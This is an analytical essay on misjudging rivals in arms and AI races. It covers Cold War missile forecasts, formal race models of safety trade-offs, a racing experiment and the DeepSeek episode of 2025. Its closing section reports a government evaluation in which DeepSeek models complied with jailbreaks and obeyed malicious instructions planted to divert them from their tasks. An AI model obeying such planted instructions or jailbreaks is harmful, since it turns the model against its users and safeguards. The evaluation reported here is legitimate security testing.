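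Michael Nacht replied that the forecasts had improved, based on comparing the total number of launchers in each forecast with the total eventually built. Wohlstetter answered that most of those launchers already existed when the later forecasts were made, so analysts got credit for counting them. He gave the example of a country that builds 100 launchers every year while a forecaster always predicts ten. In the first year, the forecast is 10 percent of the true total. By the tenth year, when 900 launchers already exist, it is 910 out of 1,000, or 91 percent, although the forecaster's yearly predictions have not improved.

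Wohlstetter therefore looked only at the growth that analysts still had to predict. The ICBM forecasts fell short by an average of about 80 silos a year, and the shortfall tended to increase. When he also excluded silos already under construction, the typical forecast was about a third of the number the Soviet Union later built. His answer to Nacht is convincing because a planner ordering new missiles needs to know how fast the rival's force will grow.

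Another objection was that the defense secretaries' figures might not reflect the intelligence agencies' views. Wohlstetter compared the secretaries' figures with Air Force forecasts, which had been well above the actual numbers in 1961 and 1962 but agreed with the official ones by 1967. He suspected that the missile gap had made overestimates embarrassing. In January 1964 Defense Secretary McNamara reminded Congress of the old exaggerations while presenting a forecast for 1967 whose midpoint turned out to be 120 silos too low.

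The 51 forecasts are still weaker evidence of a general rule than they seem. They concern one rival's forces in one period and mostly share the same assumption about Soviet aims, so they are closer to one large error than to 51 separate ones. Wohlstetter also started in 1962, just after the agencies had corrected the missile gap, and he counted only offensive weapons. In the late 1960s the agencies thought the Soviet Union might deploy as many as 7,000 anti-missile launchers. A treaty later limited it to 100, so nobody can know how many it would otherwise have built.

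Wohlstetter also took part in the dispute. In 1969 he had supported an American missile defense system that opponents said would provoke a Soviet build-up. His study is still used in such arguments. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) built on it to dispute the claim that American weapons programs cause Soviet or Russian ones. Wohlstetter's figures refute the claim that Americans always overestimated Soviet forces, but they can't show that the overestimates of the 1950s had no effect.

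### Is overestimation the rule?

Stefan Schubert raised the problem of case selection in a comment on Belfield's essay. The essay's two main cases both support its warning, while it mentions opposing cases only briefly and they do not affect its conclusions. Schubert suggested collecting all the relevant cases to see whether people generally overestimate their enemies.

Belfield conceded that his essay could not establish a pattern. It did not define the full set of cases, and critics could fairly say that he had chosen examples by their outcome. But he meant it as a cautionary tale. He wanted a machine learning researcher about to join a race to remember Szilárd and Ellsberg and check that the race is real.

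That is a good defense of the warning, because two cases are enough to show that something can happen. But Belfield's advice is stronger than the warning. He writes that before anyone supports a sprint, "we should be highly confident that there is a rival sprint occurring". Whether this standard is sensible depends on how often rivals race undetected and how much harm a late start does, and his two cases don't establish either.

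Counting every case would be hard. Abbot Smith of the CIA wrote in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that people always asked him for the estimators' score, and that his answers were usually "vague and unconvincing". One estimate may contain dozens of judgments, and a simple tally would give a trivial judgment the same weight as one that led to a weapons program. Errors that nobody acts on rarely get a name, so the famous cases are also more likely to be overestimates that changed policy.

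The agencies even erred in both directions at once. In the 1950s they tended to overestimate the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States and underestimate those aimed at Europe and Asia. They expected about 700 medium jet bombers by 1958, but by 1960 the Soviet Union had more than twice that many. In early 1960 they thought the Soviet Union would stop at 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but it eventually built 709. Garthoff attributes these errors largely to mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that a rival has the same priorities as oneself. The American estimators cared most about intercontinental weapons, while Soviet leaders also worried about the American and allied forces near their borders.

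Analysts also seem to overcorrect for their last mistake. The missile gap made them wary of high forecasts, and their low forecasts in the 1960s then led to a new alarm in the 1970s. By then both countries were fitting their ICBMs with several warheads that could hit separate targets. Some Americans projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, according to Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). Many Americans feared a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Podvig concluded on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that the United States had seriously overestimated the Soviet missiles and that the window never existed.

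These cases don't support a rule that rivals are usually weaker than they look. An analyst could learn more by asking which error the agency made last time, and whether the agency is assuming that the rival wants what the agency's own government would want.

### When haste is reasonable

Christian Ruhl, another commenter on Belfield's essay, defended the decision to build the atomic bomb. He argued that people who are very uncertain about an enemy should weigh the possible outcomes and need not start from scepticism. In the early 1940s, a murderous totalitarian government might have been the first to get nuclear weapons, and that possibility could justify a very large effort even if it was unlikely.

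Let *q* be the chance that Germany gets the bomb first if the United States does not hurry, and *L* the harm if Germany does. Let *r* be the share of that harm that an American program would prevent, and *C* the full cost of the program. On this argument, hurrying is worthwhile when *q* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *q* is greater than *C* ÷ (*rL*). If the harm would be 100 times the cost of the program, and the program would prevent half of it, hurrying is worthwhile when *q* is above 2 percent.

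The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows why the scientists did not need to think a German bomb was likely. The argument can go wrong if *C* leaves out the harm that the program may do, such as helping other countries build the weapon or bringing it into the world before anyone can control it. If the harm from losing is only four times *C*, and *r* is still one half, the chance of a German bomb has to be above 50 percent to justify hurrying.

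Belfield accepts much of Ruhl's argument. In his original essay he already said that the scientists were arguably right given what they knew at the time, and in a later version in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists he calls them "surely right" to lead the effort in 1942. But this is hard to reconcile with his advice to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before starting to sprint oneself. Nobody outside Germany could have had that confidence in 1941, and by the time anyone did, it might have been too late to catch up.

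A government can avoid some of this difficulty by starting cheaply and continuing to look for evidence. The United States more or less did this between 1939 and 1941, when it paid for research before committing to a huge industrial project. The Allies also had ways to make a German bomb less likely without building their own. Saboteurs attacked the Norwegian plant that supplied Germany with heavy water, a material for its reactor experiments, and the Allies could try to win the war before a bomb was ready. These measures reduced the risk of a German bomb whether or not Germany was racing, though none was certain to work.

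The decision to start in 1941 was therefore reasonable, even though Germany never began a crash program. The 1947 estimate of when the Soviets would have a bomb, however, was poor, because the analysts had strong evidence and explained it away. Even if their most probable date had been right, their handling of the calcium evidence would have been a mistake.

By the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, so fear of one could no longer justify continuing the Manhattan Project. The government had already spent much of the money, but the harm from introducing the weapon had not yet occurred. Officials could argue that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, or that the United States would need it after the war, but the scientists who had joined to stop Hitler had not agreed to build it for those reasons.

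## When believing a rival is close makes a racer cut safety: models and an experiment

In Ruhl's argument for building the atomic bomb, the harm from hurrying is a fixed number and the rival does not react. In a real race, each side decides how much safety to give up based on what it expects the other to do. Several research groups have modeled this mathematically. Their models can't show how dangerous a particular race is, but they can show which beliefs about a rival lead to haste and when a more accurate belief would help.

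### How much safety a leader can keep

Most later work builds on a short paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), about teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' precautions do not change these odds, because only the winner's AI is switched on.

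A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, since it has to make up for its lower capability by taking fewer precautions. Winning that way is worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Undercutting therefore pays when

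*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ/*e*, or full safety if Δ is at least as large as *e*, before the rival gains by undercutting it. A higher level would give the rival a reason to overtake, and a lower one would add risk without benefit. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) also reaches it, with the payoffs written out in full.

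If *e* = 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.4, the leader can keep its safety at 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. The rival would have to cut its safety below 0.4 to win, but it already gets an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by losing, so it has no reason to try.

If the leader overestimates its rival and believes its lead is only 0.1, it chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. It would have won with safety of 0.8, so it gains nothing from the extra risk. The expected payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2 for the leader and from 0.4 to 0.1 for the rival. This misperception is not part of Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams may lack information but never hold false beliefs.

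If the teams are exactly level, the formula gives zero safety for any enmity above zero. A separate model in *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) leads to a similar conclusion. In that model, players are highly reckless when a technology could "blow up" but gives a large advantage to whoever develops it most recklessly, even if they all care much more about surviving than about winning.

### When the rival looks out of reach

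An overestimate can also be so large that it makes a racer less hasty. This follows from what a team does when it thinks it is behind, which Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) worked out for a more general version of the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. If the team with the higher score is almost certain to win, the weaker team chooses 1 − *e* times the leader's safety, because winning with any less safety than that would be worse for it than losing.

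The table applies this to the same leader, whose true lead is 0.4, with *e* = 0.5 and a rival who knows the true positions. The leader wins in every row.

| What the leader believes | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| It is ahead by 0.4 (correct) | 0.8 | 20% |
| It is ahead by 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The two are level | 0 | 100% |
| It is behind by 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| It is behind by 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
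| It is behind by 0.5 or more | 0.5 | 50% |

The most dangerous belief is that the race is level. A leader that thinks its rival is far ahead takes less risk than one that thinks its rival is just behind, but still much more than if it knew the truth. Americans who warned of a missile gap seem to have held one of the more dangerous beliefs, since they thought the Soviet Union was pulling ahead but the United States could still catch up if it hurried.

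The calming effect depends on the level of enmity. At *e* = 1 the weaker team chooses no safety, however far behind it believes it is, because it has nothing to lose by gambling. So governments that regard each other's victory as a catastrophe would not become more careful if they thought the race was lost.

Lower enmity limits the damage from a given mistake. Bova and colleagues study a pledge in which every developer promises to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the developers value those donations as much as their own profits, pledging half halves the effective enmity. If *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the leader that wrongly believes its lead is 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

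Underestimating a rival has more complicated effects. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.4 but thinks it is ahead by 0.5, so it takes every precaution. A rival that expects this can win with safety just under 0.6, which it prefers to the 0.5 it would get by losing. The leader loses the race through complacency, and the chance of disaster doubles to about 40 percent.

But if the true lead is only 0.1 and the leader thinks it is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the rival wins with a level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30 percent. If the leader had known the true lead, the chance would have been 80 percent. Even the leader does better by being wrong, with an expected payoff of about 0.35 instead of 0.2.

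### When better information raises the risk

Racers who don't know how close they are may be safer than racers who do. Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. They thought the first was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

The results depend on enmity (*e*) and on how much the teams' capabilities vary. With two teams, *e* = 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know neither capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. With *e* = 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risks are zero, 56 and 42 percent, in the same order.

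In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, take precautions because cutting them only slightly improves an even chance of winning. Once a team knows its own capability, it cuts safety if it is weak. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team cuts safety whenever another is close behind. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning harm from true information.

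So better intelligence will not always slow a race. An accurate estimate would have calmed the leader with a true lead of 0.4 but alarmed the one with a true lead of 0.1.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the balance between calm and alarm depends on how decisive a small lead is. In the original model the higher score always wins. In theirs luck plays a part, and the chance that team *i* beats team *j* is

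e^(*mk*ᵢ) / (e^(*mk*ᵢ) + e^(*mk*ⱼ)),

where e is here the usual mathematical constant and not enmity, *k* is a team's score, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A score 0.4 higher than the rival's gives a 60 percent chance of winning when *m* is 1, 88 percent when it is 5, and 98 percent when it is 10.

Revealing capabilities has two opposite effects in this model. Racers who find out they are far apart compete less, while racers who find out they are close give up safety to get ahead. When decisiveness is low, the first effect is stronger, because neither racer gains much by cutting safety even if they are close. When decisiveness is high, the second is stronger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above about 6.

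They think decisiveness is usually low early in a technology's development and rises as the remaining steps become clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American government was spending far more. On this view, openness about capabilities helps early in a race and may do harm near the end. Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI, so it is hard to say whether a public estimate that China is close behind would do more harm than a secret one.

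Their historical examples are less convincing than the mathematics. Sputnik fits fairly well, because it revealed that the Soviet Union was closer than Eisenhower had thought and led him to speed up the American satellite program. But they also use the ICBM race to show how secrecy can push a country that believes it is behind into taking risks. They attribute the American build-up to more than 1,000 missiles to that belief, although McNamara no longer thought the United States was behind when he proposed a force of about that size. The case also fits the model poorly because the model's players simply lack information, whereas the Americans of the late 1950s had a specific but wrong estimate of Soviet missile numbers.

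Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing how weak it was. But Khrushchev bluffed, and their model can't explain when a weak rival would choose to be honest, because it takes what each side knows as given.

The original model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In one extension, the loser's work can cause one too, as when both sides test dangerous prototypes. Both then choose less safety, and the risk goes up. In another extension, a country chooses less safety when it expects its rival to be reckless. Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to democracies racing against autocracies, which they expect to care less about a disaster. So underrating a rival's caution can cause haste even if the estimate of its capability is right.

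But a close race is not always the most dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, examine when countries use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the countries are very hostile and the lagging country is fairly capable, it gambles on the unsafe technology to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If the countries are only moderately hostile, or the lagging country is not very capable, it uses the unsafe technology only if it draws level. Racers can also respond to safer technology by using it more boldly, which cancels some or all of the benefit.

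The models' results differ partly because they are based on different assumptions about what the racers know and do. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of some of this research, warns against relying too heavily on any single model, "including our own!"

### Seeing whether a rival has stopped

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can respond to a rival slowing down by slowing down too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026 version) studies a race in which this is possible. Two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

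At some point, the danger of continuing outweighs the profit from pulling ahead, even of a rival that has stopped. Past that point, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point in any equilibrium (a pair of plans where neither firm can gain by changing only its own), because a firm that stops knows the other will see this and stop too.

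When news is slow, a firm that stops first falls behind while its unaware rival keeps racing, and it is still exposed to the disaster that the rival might cause. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, although the firms might also settle on one in which both stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, racing forever is an equilibrium only when the average delay is more than 15 times as long as the average wait for disaster. Slow news is therefore a modest problem in that example, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe the AI industry.

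Distrust does more damage. Each firm now suspects that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. *Racing to Ruin* in its August version calls the opposite belief "perceived rationality". There are three cases:

- If trust is low, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- If trust is intermediate, they may both stop at once or both race until disaster, depending on what each expects.
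- If trust is high, two firms that are willing to stop are unlikely to race forever, and the limit on that probability falls quickly as trust rises.

In the same example, suppose the average delay is twice as long as the average wait for disaster. Trust is then low if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 percent chance that the other would ever stop, and only then is disaster inevitable. Trust is high if each puts that chance above about 17 percent. If each put it at 50 percent, the probability that two firms willing to stop would race forever would be at most about 4 percent.

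But the belief does not have to be true. Two firms that would both gladly stop can race until disaster because each has misjudged the other. The firms in the model have equal technology and know it, so their error is about intentions, and even a perfect count of a rival's missiles or computers would not correct it.

More transparency can at first make matters worse. Firms can stop racing together at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Learning sooner what a rival is doing makes it safer to stop first. But it also tempts each firm to break an agreement to stop together, because the firm can keep racing briefly and stop only once it has proof that the other did.

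Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other would ever stop. If news that a rival has stopped takes three times as long to arrive, on average, as the average wait for disaster, the firms can stop together because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If the news takes as long as the wait for disaster, each firm prefers to wait for proof, so neither stops and the race ends in disaster. If it takes half as long, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the firms can again avoid disaster. A government that paid for somewhat better monitoring could therefore move from the first case to the second and be worse off than before.

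*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) examines pacing, or deliberately developing a technology more slowly than is possible. In its model, firms can change speed at any time, and disaster threatens only when the technology gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a steady rate. The firms race if the danger is low, pace themselves without government enforcement if it is high, and might do either in between. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

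This result involves a different kind of information from the finding that ignorance is safest, so the two need not conflict. Learning that a rival is close gives a racer a reason to hurry, while learning that the rival has slowed down gives the racer a reason to slow down too, if it can still change course. An intelligence agency that reported only on capability would supply the more dangerous kind of information.

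### An experiment with real players

In all of these models, racers calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them. Each player ran a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step and Unsafe moved it one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

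In each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Most of the money was in a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which went to whoever was ahead at the end or was split if the players tied. A winning or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

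Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 61 units if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent, and 7 if it was 90 percent. But even a small lead won the whole prize, so a player facing somebody who always chose Safe could win it with a single Unsafe move, at a risk of only 10 percent in the most dangerous group.

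Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main hypotheses. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. But players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their taste for risk did not predict their choices.

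The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent after seeing that players were not behaving as the original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The reported averages show that players were somewhat more careful when the risk was higher, though a figure caption in the paper mistakenly describes more Unsafe play at the higher risks.

The finding in the title came from exploratory analysis, in which researchers look for patterns they did not specify in advance. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Their clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had just done so, with odds roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version of the analysis.

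The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is much weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) unless the analysis controlled for the player's first-round choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction. In a simpler analysis that assumed position had the same effect on everyone, players further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

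Even the response to the rival's last move is less certain than it looks. The association was much smaller in the preregistered analysis, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, and it narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.057). Some pairs may have been more aggressive throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

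They also modeled how four simple strategies, such as always choosing Safe or copying the rival's last move, spread through a population. The model roughly reproduces the differences between the groups. But they chose the strategies after seeing how the players behaved, so the fit only weakly supports the explanation.

The experiment also differs from an AI race in several ways. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster in the models hurts everyone. Players risked a few pounds, and every pair faced the same kind of competition, with no control group playing without a rival. Most importantly, everyone saw the true positions and the rival's previous move on the screen, so nobody could overestimate a rival's progress. To test whether a false belief causes haste, researchers would have to give some players a wrong or imprecise reading of the rival's position and compare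 them with players who saw the true one.

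## DeepSeek in January 2025: what was misread and what followed

A false belief about a rival did spread in January 2025, though there was no control group to show what would have happened without it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivaled one of the best American ones, and many people thought it had cost less than $6 million to build. Within days, investors, officials and AI companies were talking differently about the race with China. They were right to think better of DeepSeek's engineers, but most of them misunderstood the $6 million figure.

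### V3 and R1

DeepSeek, which is owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released V3, an open-weight language model, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a small piece of text), which saves a great deal of computation. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers.

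DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a preliminary version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without human examples of reasoning. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December, but had kept the method secret.

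Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) described R1 as on par with o1, and NDTV reported DeepSeek's claim that R1 was 20 to 50 times cheaper to use.

R1 did less well in independent tests. The most detailed is METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested R1 on 76 tasks in areas such as programming, cyberattacks and AI research. R1 had an even chance of completing tasks that took a human expert 35 minutes. That was slightly better than o1-preview but much worse than the latest version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made by the American company Anthropic. On the AI research tasks, R1 needed 16 hours to do about as well as o1 did in one hour.

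METR spent less than a week adapting its software to R1, so more work might have raised the scores. But another early test had a similar result. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) found that R1 came close to human performance at discovering new combinations of elements but did worse than o1, partly because it kept trying combinations that had failed.

METR concluded in March that R1 matched the best models of about seven months before, although R1 was released only four months after o1-preview. "On par with o1" was therefore a fair description of R1's mathematics but overstated its ability to carry out long tasks alone.

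### What $5.6 million paid for

The famous price comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and is for training V3, not R1. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, less powerful chips that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. The main training took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and the final adjustments took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 2.788 million, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour and got $5.576 million.

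DeepSeek warned, in the same paragraph as the total, that the figure excluded research and smaller experiments on the model's design and data before the final training run. It also excludes salaries and the roughly $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1's additional training.

Many readers missed these limits. In Fortune's *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) wrote that DeepSeek had released R1 in December and trained it for less than $6 million, confusing R1 with V3. He added, though, that the figure left out research. Bank of America called the figure "misleading" for the same reason, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*.

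The number of chip-hours itself is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to predict that a model like V3 should take about 2.5 million chip-hours to train. DeepSeek is therefore unlikely to have hidden a much larger final run, but the estimate can't show how much the company had spent before that run.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, a family that includes the H800. They would have cost about $1 billion, nearly 180 times the price of the final training run. People who contrasted DeepSeek's $6 million with the billions that American companies spent were comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies.

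This differs from the missile gap, when Khrushchev lied about how many missiles he had. DeepSeek had correctly described its figure in print a month before the panic, so anyone could have made a better estimate by reading one more sentence.

### An underestimate corrected, an overestimate created

Many Americans had thought China was further behind. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put the American lead at two or three years. By December, before the panic, he said that China had caught up remarkably in six months. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) suggests that both statements were reasonable when he made them. It found that V3 brought open-weight models to the level of the best models from six months earlier. Open-weight models had previously lagged much further behind.

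In a newspaper article shortly before the shock, Amodei and Matt Pottinger had also written about China's weakness, arguing that the best Chinese AI chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's. R1 did not disprove that, because DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips.

The surprise turned into alarm over the last weekend of January, when DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's American App Store. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing $589 billion of its value. The Edge Singapore reported that this was the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history, about twice the previous record. Dell, Oracle and Super Micro Computer each fell by at least 8.7 percent, according to NBC DFW.

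Andreessen's comparison of R1 to Sputnik is more apt than he may have intended. Sputnik proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, but not that it had many missiles. R1 likewise proved that DeepSeek could build a good reasoning model, but left open whether it could do so without a large stock of chips and whether its next model would overtake the American ones.

President Trump called R1 "a wake-up call for our industries" that same Monday and said they needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". In the longer text of his remarks in The Daily Wire, he also welcomed a cheaper method because American companies could copy it and spend less for the same result. He cautioned that "nobody really knows" whether the claims about DeepSeek were true, but most reports left that out.

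Two beliefs were spreading at once: that China was close behind, which gave American companies a reason to hurry, and that the frontier was cheap to reach, which gave them a reason to buy fewer chips. The second belief sank Nvidia's shares. Robert Trager of Oxford University, who helped write two of the race models described earlier, told Meyer that investors thought a company could follow the leader closely and capture much of the gain. If they were right, being first would not be worth the far larger investment it required, but Trager said nobody knew yet whether they were.

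The 1950s estimates did not have this double effect, because more Soviet missiles always seemed to be a reason to build more American ones. In 2025 the false belief was mostly the one about cost, which was a reason to build more slowly.

DeepSeek's own chief executive thought that chips still mattered. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". If DeepSeek had found a way to reach the frontier without much computing power, the bans would have been less of a problem for it.

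### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

Amodei published his essay two days after the crash. He accepted that V3 contained "genuine and impressive innovations" but argued that its training cost was about what one should have expected. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before V3, so an equally good model should by then have cost three or four times less. He also judged V3 to be enough worse than Sonnet to halve the expected cost again. On this reasoning, a V3 that only kept up with the trend would have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

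He would say only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If it cost about $45 million, eight times V3's $5.6 million, V3 was on trend. If it cost $30 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted.

The conclusion depends on the guess that costs fall fourfold a year. Amodei's team had estimated in 2020 that better algorithms reduced costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year, though that estimate excluded better hardware and he thought progress had since sped up. If costs were actually halving each year, V3 should have cost about a quarter as much as Sonnet, or $11 million if Sonnet cost $45 million, and DeepSeek would have been well ahead of the trend.

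A comparison with Meta is also less favorable to Amodei's argument. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, with better chips than DeepSeek's and similar or worse performance. That is eleven times as many as V3 took. Meta had released the model only five months before V3, and a fourfold yearly trend would explain a factor of less than two in that time. Amodei could speak only for Anthropic, and DeepSeek seems to have been roughly level with Anthropic in efficiency but far ahead of Meta. That is good evidence that people had underestimated DeepSeek's engineers.

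Amodei was less impressed by R1, which he said essentially replicated o1. He thought several companies could now build such models because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and a little spending still bought large gains. He expected this to end once everyone was spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. His assessment may undervalue R1-Zero, since DeepSeek had worked out and published a method that OpenAI was keeping secret.

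Amodei also had a stake in the matter, because Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China a few weeks before. In his essay he wrote that DeepSeek's success made those controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago". 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* criticized this as an argument for living under all-powerful American AI rather than all-powerful Chinese AI.

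If DeepSeek had failed, supporters of the controls could have said that the controls were working, which raises the question of what news about the company could have counted against them. But part of Amodei's argument can be checked. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive probably in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He reasoned that a Chinese company might smuggle tens of thousands, but hardly millions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Meyer that the controls had so far reduced China's training capacity by only 10 to 15 percent and might need another year or two to have much effect.

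Amodei's facts about the cost hold up whatever his motives, because DeepSeek's own table supports the most important one. But his case for the controls also depended on his warning that a China with enough chips might take "a commanding lead on the global stage", and not only in AI. He lowered his readers' estimate of DeepSeek while raising their estimate of the harm from losing to China. In the simple game at the start, a large enough harm makes a country speed up even when it thinks its rival probably won't.

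### The American government's test

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

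DeepSeek had also lost the price advantage it was known for. One American model cost 35 percent less to use, on average, than V3.1 for similar performance. The comparison excludes training costs, but it fits Amodei's forecast that American companies would soon achieve the same savings.

DeepSeek's models were also much easier to misuse. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the most secure of them complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Programs built on it were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. Yet downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by almost 1,000 percent since January.

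The evaluation calls for careful reading. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees CAISI, introduced it by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Solving 20 percent fewer tasks is a real deficit, but "far behind" is a politician's description of it. Some of the benchmarks are private, so companies can't train on the answers, but outsiders can't check the results either. The cost comparison depends on which single American model was chosen, and CAISI tested for the Chinese government's narratives but ran no similar test for American ones.

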